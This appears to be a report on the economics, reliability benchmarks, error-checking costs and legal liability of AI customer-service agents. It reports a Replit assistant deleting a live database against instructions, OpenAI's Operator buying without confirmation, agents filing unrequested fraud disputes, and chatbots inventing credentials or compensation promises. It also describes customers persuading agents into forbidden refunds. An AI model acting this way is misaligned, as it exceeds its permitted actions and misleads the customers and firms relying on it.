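Delta told investors in July 2026 that its net promoter score during disruptions had risen by more than 25 points. This score is the share of customers who would strongly recommend a company minus the share who would not. Delta credited better communication with customers, simpler rebooking, more self-service and the continuing rollout of Concierge.

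Concierge could have contributed only a little to the gain. It had supported only "thousands" of interactions by August, while Delta carries millions of passengers a month. Customers also gave Delta's staff record-high ratings in the same quarter. Better-informed staff and a simpler rebooking page are more likely explanations.

### Why telecom calls are different

Telecom customers call at a fairly steady rate, mostly about bills, faults, plan changes and cancellations. Network failures cause sudden peaks, but an agent can handle these more easily than a grounded fleet. Stranded passengers each need a different journey, whereas everyone affected by a network failure needs the same answer, such as "engineers expect to restore service by six", and the repair solves everyone's problem at once.

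Mistakes are also usually easier to undo. If an agent moves a customer to the wrong plan, the company can move the customer back and credit the next bill. Moving a phone number to a new SIM card is an important exception, because criminals who persuade a phone company to do this can receive the victim's bank codes. A sensible company would require strong identity checks for these requests, however simple they look.

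These differences suggest that telecoms could automate a larger share of their contacts than airlines. But telecoms have a reason to keep staff on the calls that earn money. Suppose 100 customers who each pay $50 a month call to cancel. Staff would persuade 30 to stay for another year, and an AI agent would persuade 20. The ten extra customers are worth $6,000 in revenue, before subtracting any discounts that staff offered to keep them.

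Each call takes 15 minutes, so at $36 an hour the 100 calls cost $900 in wages. Even an AI agent that cost nothing would lose the company money unless it kept at least 28 or 29 customers, because the $900 saved equals the revenue from only one and a half customers. This calculation treats revenue as profit, which is roughly fair when serving one more customer on an existing network costs little.

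The same arithmetic could make adoption very fast. An AI agent that persuaded 35 customers to stay would bring in $3,000 more than staff and save their wages too. A company could compare the two by sending half its callers to the agent and half to staff. Its billing records show who stayed, so retention is easier to measure than most customer service outcomes.

Airlines lose less than phone companies when an AI agent makes cancelling easy. Delta can issue an eCredit and keep the money, while a phone company loses the customer's monthly payments.

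TELUS Digital's survey of contact-centre executives only partly fits this account. Firms used AI-assisted staff more often for customer retention than for billing, but they used them as often for technical support as for retention, even though support calls seldom bring in money directly. This may be because a fault that a restart doesn't fix can take a long conversation to diagnose.

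## How often agents get customer requests wrong, and who catches the mistakes

An agent that moves a phone customer to the wrong plan does little harm if someone notices before the next bill. The harm from letting an agent work without approval depends on how often it makes mistakes, how many of them people catch, and how much damage the rest do. Researchers have measured error rates in detail with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In these tests, agents do not consistently make more mistakes with customers than on internal work. If mistakes slow the spread of customer-facing agents, it is probably because people catch a smaller share of them or because the uncaught ones do more damage, but there is much less data on either.

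### A simulated customer and a database

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test whether an agent can serve a customer from start to finish. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a language model plays the customer, and the agent works from a written policy and a database of orders or bookings.

The simulated customer has private instructions. The customer with the $54.04 water bottle, for example, is Mei Davis, who also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will let her do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions describe her as sad, in debt and very brief.

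When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct result, which the researchers worked out in advance. The agent passes only if it returned the right bottle from the right order, refunded her credit card, made no other change and told her both amounts. The program doesn't check the agent's tone or the steps it took, so it misses policy breaches that leave no trace in the database, such as a skipped confirmation.

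### Eight successes in a row

A service agent gets the same kind of request again and again, so Yao and colleagues also measured how consistently it succeeds. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of them has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8).

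Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because they can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. Suppose an agent passes a task on three of four tries. Of the six possible pairs of tries, three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%, and all six contain at least one, so pass@2 is 100%. Pass^k suits customer service better because a customer can't choose the best of several attempts at a refund.

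The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always passed 90 of 100 tasks and always failed the other ten, its single-attempt score and its pass^8 would both be 90%. Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 was about 25%, compared with the 2% expected if all the tasks were equally hard.

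Newer models' failures are even more concentrated in particular tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a study by Microsoft and several universities, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts, and on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of the tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded on all 20 attempts for almost none of them. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts, but on all 20 for only 10.9% of the tasks.

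An agent that is right 90% of the time fails 100 customers in 1,000, whether its mistakes are concentrated in one kind of request or scattered at random. If it always fails on, say, partial cancellations, the firm can send those to staff and let the agent handle the rest. If its mistakes are scattered, the firm has to check everything or accept the errors.

### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

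Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They divided it into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails or someone words a request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
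- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

The researchers, all at Princeton, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, whose general research tasks involve web browsing and files. Each agent did every task five times. It also did the tasks with reworded instructions and with tools that failed at random, and it rated its confidence after each task.

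Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which tests customer service, and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, shows accuracy ranging from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranging only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

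The reliability score leaves out accuracy by design, so this finding is easy to misread. Its measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. An agent that improved from 0% to 80% success would therefore score lower on consistency, though any firm would prefer it. Some robustness scores also had little room to rise because they were already near the maximum. Error rates have fallen a great deal, but the study shows that the remaining errors have not become much easier to anticipate.

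Most models handled tool timeouts well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the same instruction. This is a particular problem in customer service, because a firm can standardize the forms its accounts department uses but can't stop one customer from writing "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan".

On the airline tasks, the researchers also looked for four kinds of violation: unauthorized changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around a rule. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common in every model. The newest models had far fewer violations than the older ones, and most were of low or moderate severity.

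### Faults in the test itself

The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found faults in the remaining 24. Some answer keys were wrong, for instance requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy did not allow it. Other tasks were ambiguous or involved changes to flights on dates that had already passed.

The faulty tasks made agents look much worse than they were. The best accuracy is 58.8% on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the page for the 26 sound ones. Removing the faulty tasks therefore cuts the best agent's apparent failure rate from 41% to 17%. With only 26 tasks, each one is worth almost four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

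### Scores in late 2026

Easier tests no longer separate the best agents. In *τ²-Bench Telecom*, the telecom version of τ-bench, the agent has to guide a customer through fixing a phone fault. The highest score listed by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is 99.1%.

Bank support is much harder. *τ-knowledge* describes a test released in March 2026 by Sierra, which sells customer service agents and created τ-bench. The agent has to search 698 documents about accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures while it talks to the customer. The average task needs information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

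When the benchmark launched, the best model passed 25.5% of the banking tasks on the first try and 9.3% on all four tries. Even when the researchers gave the agent the right documents, it passed about 40%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 led a later round with 37.4% on the first try and 20.6% on all four. By December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, about double the best score at launch, though the two organizations may have run the test differently.

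Airlines and phone companies that want to automate calls have to use less accurate agents than companies that automate chats, but voice agents are catching up. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score on the voice version of the older tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text.

Two recent tests cover both customer requests and internal work, and their results differ on which is harder. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a paper from Salesforce, tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine kinds of business. On average, the systems passed 56% of the customer support tasks, the lowest rate for any category. The next lowest was travel at 77%, and the highest was onboarding at 90%. All 16 systems did worse on customer support than on the test as a whole.

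Li and colleagues found no consistent gap between agents' success rates with customers and with employees. Their tasks include customers of a shop, a travel company and a car insurer, and employees who ask their company's IT or HR department for help. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on about 65% of attempts with customers and 68% with employees, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on 69% with customers and 60% with employees. Averaged across 14 models, success rates were highest for the shop (59%) and lowest for the insurer (33%), with the two internal departments at 36% and 37%.

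Other office work is also difficult for agents. Artificial Analysis reported in September that GPT-6 Astra completed 41.6% of workflows without breaking a rule in AutomationBench-AA, a test covering finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 32.1%. The test requires agents to find the right software functions themselves and complete every objective, so the figures aren't comparable with τ-bench scores, but they don't suggest that back-office work is easy for agents.

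The table shows the leading model in each test and, where the researchers repeated the tasks, the share of tasks it got right every time. The tests include *E-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-step work in software products.

| Test | One attempt | Every attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support (τ²-Bench Telecom) | 99.1% (JT-35B-Flash) | | Artificial Analysis |
| Nine kinds of business (CRM-Agent-Bench) | 85.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 78.2% of tasks, three attempts | Banerjee and colleagues |
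| Work in software products (E-Bench) | 73.8% (Kimi-K3) | 58.8% of tasks, three attempts | *E-Bench* |
| Customers' and employees' requests (Thinkingbox) | 66.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 47.5% of tasks, 20 attempts | Li and colleagues |
| Bank support (τ³-Banking) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | | Artificial Analysis |
| Office workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | 41.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | | Artificial Analysis |

An agent that scores 56% will not necessarily mistreat 44% of customers once deployed. Researchers choose tasks hard enough to show differences between models, while firms start with the easy ones. A failed task may also mean the agent left something undone, which is usually less harmful than a wrong payment. But the simulated customers in Li and colleagues' test are cooperative and keep to one goal, so real customers may be harder to serve.

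The error rate also depends on how carefully a firm builds its agent. In *ττ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), AI models built complete customer service agents from a company's handbooks, emails, call recordings and spreadsheets. The best of these agents passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents designed by experts. The models searched the records by keyword without reading them properly, and they rarely asked the simulated client about unwritten rules. A firm that rushes the job can expect similar problems, even with an excellent model.

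### What a mistake costs

Whether errors are caught and how much damage they do can matter more than how often they happen. Let p be the share of cases the agent gets wrong, and L the average cost of an uncaught error, including refunds, complaints, lost customers and legal claims. If the agent works live with nobody checking, errors cost the firm an average of pL per case.

If an employee checks each case before it takes effect, the cost per case is

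v + p × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

where v is the cost of a check, d is the chance that the check catches an error, and r is the cost of redoing a case after the employee catches one. The firm pays v on every case. When there is an error, it pays r if the check works and L if it doesn't.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gets 5% of cases wrong, a check costs $0.50 and catches 90% of errors, redoing a case costs $4, and an uncaught error costs $60. Live work, which goes out unchecked, costs an average of 0.05 × $60, or $3.00 per case. Reviewed work costs $0.50 + 0.05 × (0.9 × $4 + 0.1 × $60), or $0.98.

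If automation saves $3 per case before these costs, live work breaks even at an error rate of 5% and reviewed work at about 26%. A firm could therefore use a fairly poor agent to draft documents for employees but would need a good one to answer customers directly. In this example, the back office would automate much earlier, even with the same model and error rate.

The result changes if the errors are hard to see, as they would be if the employee were checking bookkeeping entries and the agent sometimes chose a plausible but wrong account. If the check catches only 20% of these errors, and each one that escapes costs $400 because it distorts the tax return and an accountant has to trace it months later, reviewed work costs $0.50 + 0.05 × ($0.80 + $320), or $16.54 per case. This is more than five times the cost of the unsupervised customer agent, and the bookkeeping agent would need an error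 rate below 0.8% to break even.

| Work | Chance that a check catches an error | Cost of an error that escapes | Cost per case at 5% errors | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live customer agent | No check | $60 | $3.00 | 5% |
| Same work, reviewed | 90% | $60 | $0.98 | 26% |
| Bookkeeping, reviewed | 20% | $400 | $16.54 | 0.8% |
| Bookkeeping, unreviewed | No check | $400 | $20.00 | 0.75% |

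Which work is cheaper to automate therefore depends on how easily errors are caught and how much damage they do, not on the department. Back-office work has the advantage when its errors are easy to see, such as a misread invoice total that does not match the purchase order, but not when they look like normal work.

The calculation counts all of an agent's errors as new costs, but staff make mistakes too. If staff get 3% of the same cases wrong and each error costs the same $60, replacing them with the live agent adds only 2% × $60, or $1.20, in error costs per case. The break-even error rate rises from 5% to 8%. A firm that does not know its staff's error rate will tend to be too strict with its agent.

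The formula also leaves out the time a customer in a chat would wait for each check, so v understates the cost of reviewing live conversations.

### Who does the checking

Reviewing every case saves money when v is less than p × d × (L − r). With the first set of figures, the right-hand side is $2.52, well above the $0.50 cost of a check. If the error rate falls to 1%, the right-hand side drops to about $0.50, and the check barely pays for itself. Better models therefore reduce the value of human review in every department. Once a firm no longer needs review, the back office also loses its main advantage over customer service.

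Reviewers may also become less careful as agents improve. At an error rate of 5%, an employee who checks 100 cases a day sees about five errors. At 0.5%, the employee sees about one every two days and has less reason to read each case closely.

Reading the conversation often isn't enough to catch a mistake. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, an agent completed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its replies were correct and it took the right steps in the right order, but the customer's loyalty balance ended at 310 points instead of 155. Across the 16 systems, there were 650 runs, about 40 per system, in which the reply passed but the task as a whole failed, and a supervisor who read only the transcripts would have approved most of them.

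Sierra noticed a similar problem in its banking test. Many models did what the customer asked and then took an extra action that seemed helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a request for a replacement card. To catch these extra actions, a checker has to look at the bank's records as well as the chat.

Software can do some of the checking at almost no cost per case, such as comparing a refund with the price the customer paid or an invoice with the purchase order. Software development has the best checks, because automated tests show whether code works and a colleague usually reads it before release. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for the wide adoption of AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. These checks may help explain why companies in McKinsey's survey were scaling agents in IT and software engineering about twice as often as in corporate finance,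 where a wrong entry can look like a right one.

An agent could also flag the cases it is least sure about, so that employees check only those. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases, gets 50 wrong, and flags 100 cases that include 30 of the errors. Employees check the flagged cases and catch 27 errors. The checks cost $50, redoing the 27 cases costs $108, and the 23 uncaught errors cost $1,380. The total is $1,538, or $1.54 per case, which is about half the cost of live work. Nine out of ten customers get an immediate answer.

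Letting an agent decide when to ask for help works only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Princeton's tracker measures this by comparing each agent's confidence on tasks it passed and tasks it failed. When one of each was picked at random, the best agent was more confident about the task it passed 75% of the time and the worst 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Recent models have generally improved on this measure for the airline customer-service tasks but not for GAIA's general-assistant tasks, so customer service may be one of the better places to let agents decide when to ask for help.

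Customers also do some of the checking for free. The $60 in the example might be an average of two outcomes. If 80% of the affected customers complain and the firm fixes the mistake for $15 each, and the other 20% leave without complaining and cost $240 each in lost business, the average is $60. If only 50% complained, L would rise to $127.50, so making complaints easy would reduce L.

However, customers don't catch every kind of mistake. A shopper who is charged twice will probably write again the same day, but one who gets two refunds may say nothing. Wrong amounts are the most common violation in the Princeton study, so a firm needs its own check on overpayments, or it will learn mainly about the errors that cost its customers money.

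### Visible and hidden mistakes

Many public examples of agent mistakes reached the press because people outside the organization could see them. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Anyone could question the New York chatbot, including journalists looking for mistakes.

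A failure like this can cost far more than the conversation. Suppose one error in 100,000 becomes a news story and costs the firm $1 million in lost business. That adds $10 to the average cost of an error and, at a 5% error rate, $0.50 to the average cost of a case. At that rate, an agent handling all 40,000 of the furniture retailer's monthly contacts would make 2,000 errors a month, and the retailer could expect one such story about every four years. A manager who remembers a story about another firm may estimate a much higher risk.

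But a visible mistake is also useful, because the first complaint about an invented returns policy reveals a gap in the firm's instructions. Since the agent applies the same instructions to everyone, the firm can search its records for other customers who got the same answer and send them all a correction. Finding out which of 500 service staff have misunderstood a policy takes much longer.

Hidden errors, by contrast, can build up. Microsoft's invoice agent relies partly on a supplier's earlier invoices, so if it chooses the wrong account in January and the employee approves the draft, it may repeat the mistake in February. The February draft then matches the January invoice, which gives the reviewer more reason to approve it. The error can therefore last longer than it would if each month's check were independent. In that case, a reviewer with a 20% chance of catching the error each month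 would miss it for a whole year only about 7% of the time.

People notice some internal failures immediately. In another example from the Princeton study, a Replit coding assistant deleted a company's live database, although its instructions forbade this. Errors that stay hidden tend to be small and plausible, such as a cost in the wrong category or a contract summary that leaves out a clause, so they rarely appear in the press.

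This difference also affects how reliable managers think their agents are. A support manager sees the agent's mistakes in the complaints queue every morning, while a finance manager may see none until an audit. If both agents get 5% of cases wrong, the finance agent will look more reliable, and the firm will probably expand its use sooner. Some of the back office's apparent lead may therefore come from mistakes that nobody has found yet, though no survey has measured how much.

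Some customers may also try to talk an agent into a refund that the policy forbids, and they can start a new chat whenever an attempt fails. If a trick works on 2% of attempts, it has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts. Error rates measured with honest customers therefore understate the chance that a persistent, dishonest one will eventually succeed. The Princeton study did not test deliberate attacks.

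### Pressure to skip the check

The calculations so far assume that firms check work whenever checking is profitable. The economist Christian Catalini and his co-authors argue that firms will deploy unverified work even then. AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but verifying it still takes human time, so verification becomes the largest remaining cost and the obvious one to cut.

A few more invented figures show how checking becomes a larger share of the total cost as agents become less expensive to run. If an agent costs $0.50 per case and a check costs another $0.50, checking is half the total. If the agent's cost falls to $0.05, checking is 91%. At $36 an hour, $0.50 pays for 50 seconds of an employee's time, so checking 10,000 cases a day would take about 17 full-time employees. Once the agent's cost had fallen, a competitor that skipped the checks could charge less than half as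 much per case.

A firm can profit from skipping review even when doing so is wasteful overall, because customers bear part of the cost of its mistakes. Suppose an error costs $60, of which customers bear $50 in lost time and money and the firm bears $10. Unreviewed work then costs the firm $0.50 per case and reviewed work costs it $0.73, so skipping review saves the firm $0.23. When customers' losses are included, unreviewed work costs $3.00 per case and reviewed work $0.98. Laws that make firms pay for their agents' mistakes would shift some of the $50 to the firm.

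In the back office, the firm itself usually bears the loss from a hidden error, but the manager who saved money by cutting verification may have changed jobs before the error is found. Managers there are therefore also tempted to leave work unverified, perhaps more so than in customer-facing work, since no customer complains in the meantime.

The evidence on whether firms behave this way is mixed. Microsoft's plan to make some human steps in its invoice process optional fits the argument, as does the Delta email that went out with the AI tool's introduction still attached. But Anthropic found that people allow agents less independence than the models could handle, and the developers Pan and colleagues interviewed still required human approval at critical steps. Those developers volunteered to talk to researchers, so they may be more careful than most. Price pressure also takes time to change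 what firms do, and in 2025 few firms had competitors running large operations on unchecked agents.

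## Who is liable when an agent misinforms a customer

Courts and tribunals have ruled on what a chatbot told someone in only a few cases, and firms have lost most of them. In the best known, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Companies in Europe also have new duties, such as telling customers when they are dealing with AI. There is little evidence that these rulings and duties have kept firms from using customer-facing agents, although they have affected what some firms let their chatbots say.

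### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page on the airline's website stating that the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

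Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars) and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund, so Moffatt went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

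The tribunal treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- What it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It was negligent in saying so.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the information.
- Relying on it caused Moffatt a loss.

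Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and Air Canada owed him a duty of care because he was its customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full price.

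The case became famous for Air Canada's other argument, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain why. Rivers concluded that the airline was in effect describing the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

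Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The decision contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour. The damages should have been $670.88, based on the fares and taxes listed in the decision.

### What the ruling leaves open

Courts do not have to follow the Moffatt ruling. Business Law Today points out that it is "not a court decision". Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case from documents without an oral hearing. In an email to other legal scholars a few days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

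Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never gave the tribunal the relevant text, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a company could exclude liability for its chatbot in its terms and conditions. The airline also provided no information about how the chatbot worked. A firm that could show that it had tested its agent carefully might persuade a tribunal that it had not been negligent, even if the agent had given a wrong answer.

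Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model. Moffatt's conversation was almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most customer service chatbots still followed scripts. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A stronger test of liability is a case in which a chatbot invents something its owner never wrote.

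### The doctors who were not specialists

A German court decided such a case in May 2026. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, has two managing directors who appear in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, Aesthetify's chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. Neither had completed specialist training, and the company's website had never claimed that they had. The site did advertise other doctors' specialist titles, which the chatbot may have wrongly attributed to the directors.

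Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sent a warning letter and then sued. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers did not reflect any human decision. The company also said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and supplied it only with correct material, and that nobody could have foreseen the answers.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2021 that when software assembles a contract by itself, the company behind it is the one acting. The judges in Hamm applied the same reasoning to the chatbot. They also found that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot, because after the warning letter it had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. Patients were bound to ask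 about qualifications, so the company should have dealt with the question before launch.

Aesthetify also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The judges found no evidence of this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that if customers distrusted chatbots, Aesthetify would hardly have used one.

Unlike Moffatt, the association did not have to show negligence or that any customer had lost money. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. The company could be fined up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. The judges left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions, as customers trying to trick an agent might. The ruling may still be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal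 to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed it as not final in June.

On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The case concerned a search engine and the publishers it described, so it is only indirectly relevant to customer service. But the judges rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources.

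Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the Munich ruling as the accountability AI needs. According to Heaton, they believe the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, because a company that hired people to write the summaries would be liable for their mistakes.

The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision as of June. The firm thinks the Canadian and German rulings may point towards courts holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable even without negligence, for chatbots on their own websites. Two low-profile cases are weak evidence of a trend, and one of them formally required negligence.

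American law is nevertheless moving against the defence Air Canada used. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that others share the blame. The CFPB, the consumer-finance regulator, warned in a 2023 paper that financial companies risk breaking existing law if their chatbots give inaccurate information.

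### When an agent makes a promise

A wrong statement about a policy is different from an offer that the customer accepts. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a February 2026 Reddit post in which the owner of a small British shop said that a chatbot had offered a customer 80% off and the customer had then placed an order of more than £8,000. If that was the price before the discount, honouring the offer would cost the shop over £6,400 in revenue.

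The article's title refers to apparent authority, the principle that a business can be bound by a deal made by someone it allows to appear to speak for it, even if that person had no permission to make it. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers invites them to believe the chatbot's offers. But the customer's belief has to be reasonable, and a court may doubt that anyone took an 80% discount on a large order seriously, especially if the customer spent an hour persuading the chatbot to offer it.

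A Chinese court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise of compensation. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000* reports that a user named Liang caught a chatbot giving false information. The chatbot promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested a court in which to sue. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The first-instance court held that AI cannot make a legally recognized expression of intent, so the chatbot's promise was not a binding offer.

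This does not directly contradict the other rulings. Liang sued a chatbot's developer over a promise the chatbot had made up about itself, while Moffatt relied on a company's description of its own fares. A court could accept both positions by holding that a chatbot cannot create a contract but its owner must still compensate customers it misleads. The difference affects how much a customer can recover. Compensation for being misled would put the British customer back where they started, perhaps by cancelling the order, whereas enforcing the contract would give them the goods at 80% off.

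### The duty to say that it is AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A shop that uses a vendor's agent without changing or rebranding it is a deployer and does not have this duty. A company that substantially changes the agent or puts its own brand on it no longer counts as a deployer and may have to comply as a provider.

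Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to do this. Fines for breaking these transparency rules go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles.

The disclosure rule is easy to follow, since one sentence at the start of a chat may be enough. It applies to customer-facing agents but largely not to back-office systems. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists direct communication between the system and a person as one of the conditions for the duty. An assistant that only drafts replies for service staff would probably not meet that condition, because an employee communicates with the customer.

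Telling customers they are talking to AI does not appear to protect a firm from liability for what the AI tells them. The German courts in both cases refused to accept that people discount an answer because it comes from a machine. A notice that the agent may be wrong could still affect whether a tribunal thinks a customer reasonably relied on the agent, but a firm can hardly tell customers to ignore an agent it offers as its help desk.

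### Product liability leaves out lost money

The EU has also revised its product liability rules, which make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. The revised directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). EU countries must write it into national law by that date. Germany's version was due to take effect the same day but was still a draft in June, according to the law firm McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*.

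The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software, including AI systems, as a product and treats its developer as a manufacturer. People can claim for injury, including medically certified psychological harm, and for damage to their property or personal data, but not for financial loss alone. Moffatt, who lost only money, would have no claim under it and would have to rely on national contract or consumer law, which the directive leaves intact.

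ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also concludes that companies selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault when an agent physically harms someone, but not when it loses that person's money. Most of what customer-facing agents do at shops, banks and airlines involves money, so the directive will probably affect few of their mistakes.

Liability is less clear when wrong advice leads to an injury. The directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, but covers software that causes damage when it runs. If a heating company's AI agent tells a customer to open the wrong valve and the customer is burned, the two sides will dispute whether the answer was information or a fault in the software. The directive's preamble does not mention this situation.

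The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The debate focused more on harm from AI developers' models, including during testing, than on customer-service errors such as wrong answers about refunds. For now, a customer who loses money because of an agent's mistake must rely on national law, so the outcome may differ between, for example, Germany and France.

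### The right to a person

Spain has gone further than the EU by giving customers a right to human service. Its customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), took effect on 28 December 2025 and gave companies twelve months to adapt. It covers large companies and suppliers of essential services, including energy, passenger transport, communications and finance. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* gives the thresholds for large companies as 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €43 million in assets. In finance and telecoms, existing sector rules take priority, according to the legal publisher Tirant (2025).

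Companies may use AI agents and bots, but not as the only way to get help. The law firm Monlex says that customers can ask for a person at any point, and that companies must respond to 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) instead describes three minutes as the average time within which a caller must be able to explain the problem and ask for a person. That requirement is easier to meet, because an AI agent could take the first part of the call.

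The law limits staff cuts more than it limits the use of agents. Suppose a company gets 1,000 customer contacts a day and an agent resolves half of them. At five minutes of staff time each, the agent saves 2,500 minutes. If 100 of those 500 customers use their right to deal with a person, the saving falls to 2,000 minutes. The agent is still worth using, but the company needs about one more employee to cover the other 500 minutes.

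Peaks in demand are a bigger problem. During a mass cancellation, an airline that has cut its staff to match an ordinary day will miss the three-minute target by a wide margin. It may still meet the target on average over a year, depending on how Spanish regulators calculate the average. In the United States, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America bill would also give customers the right to speak to a person.

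The table shows which kinds of work each rule mainly affects.

| Rule | Customer-facing agent | Agent assist | Back-office agent |
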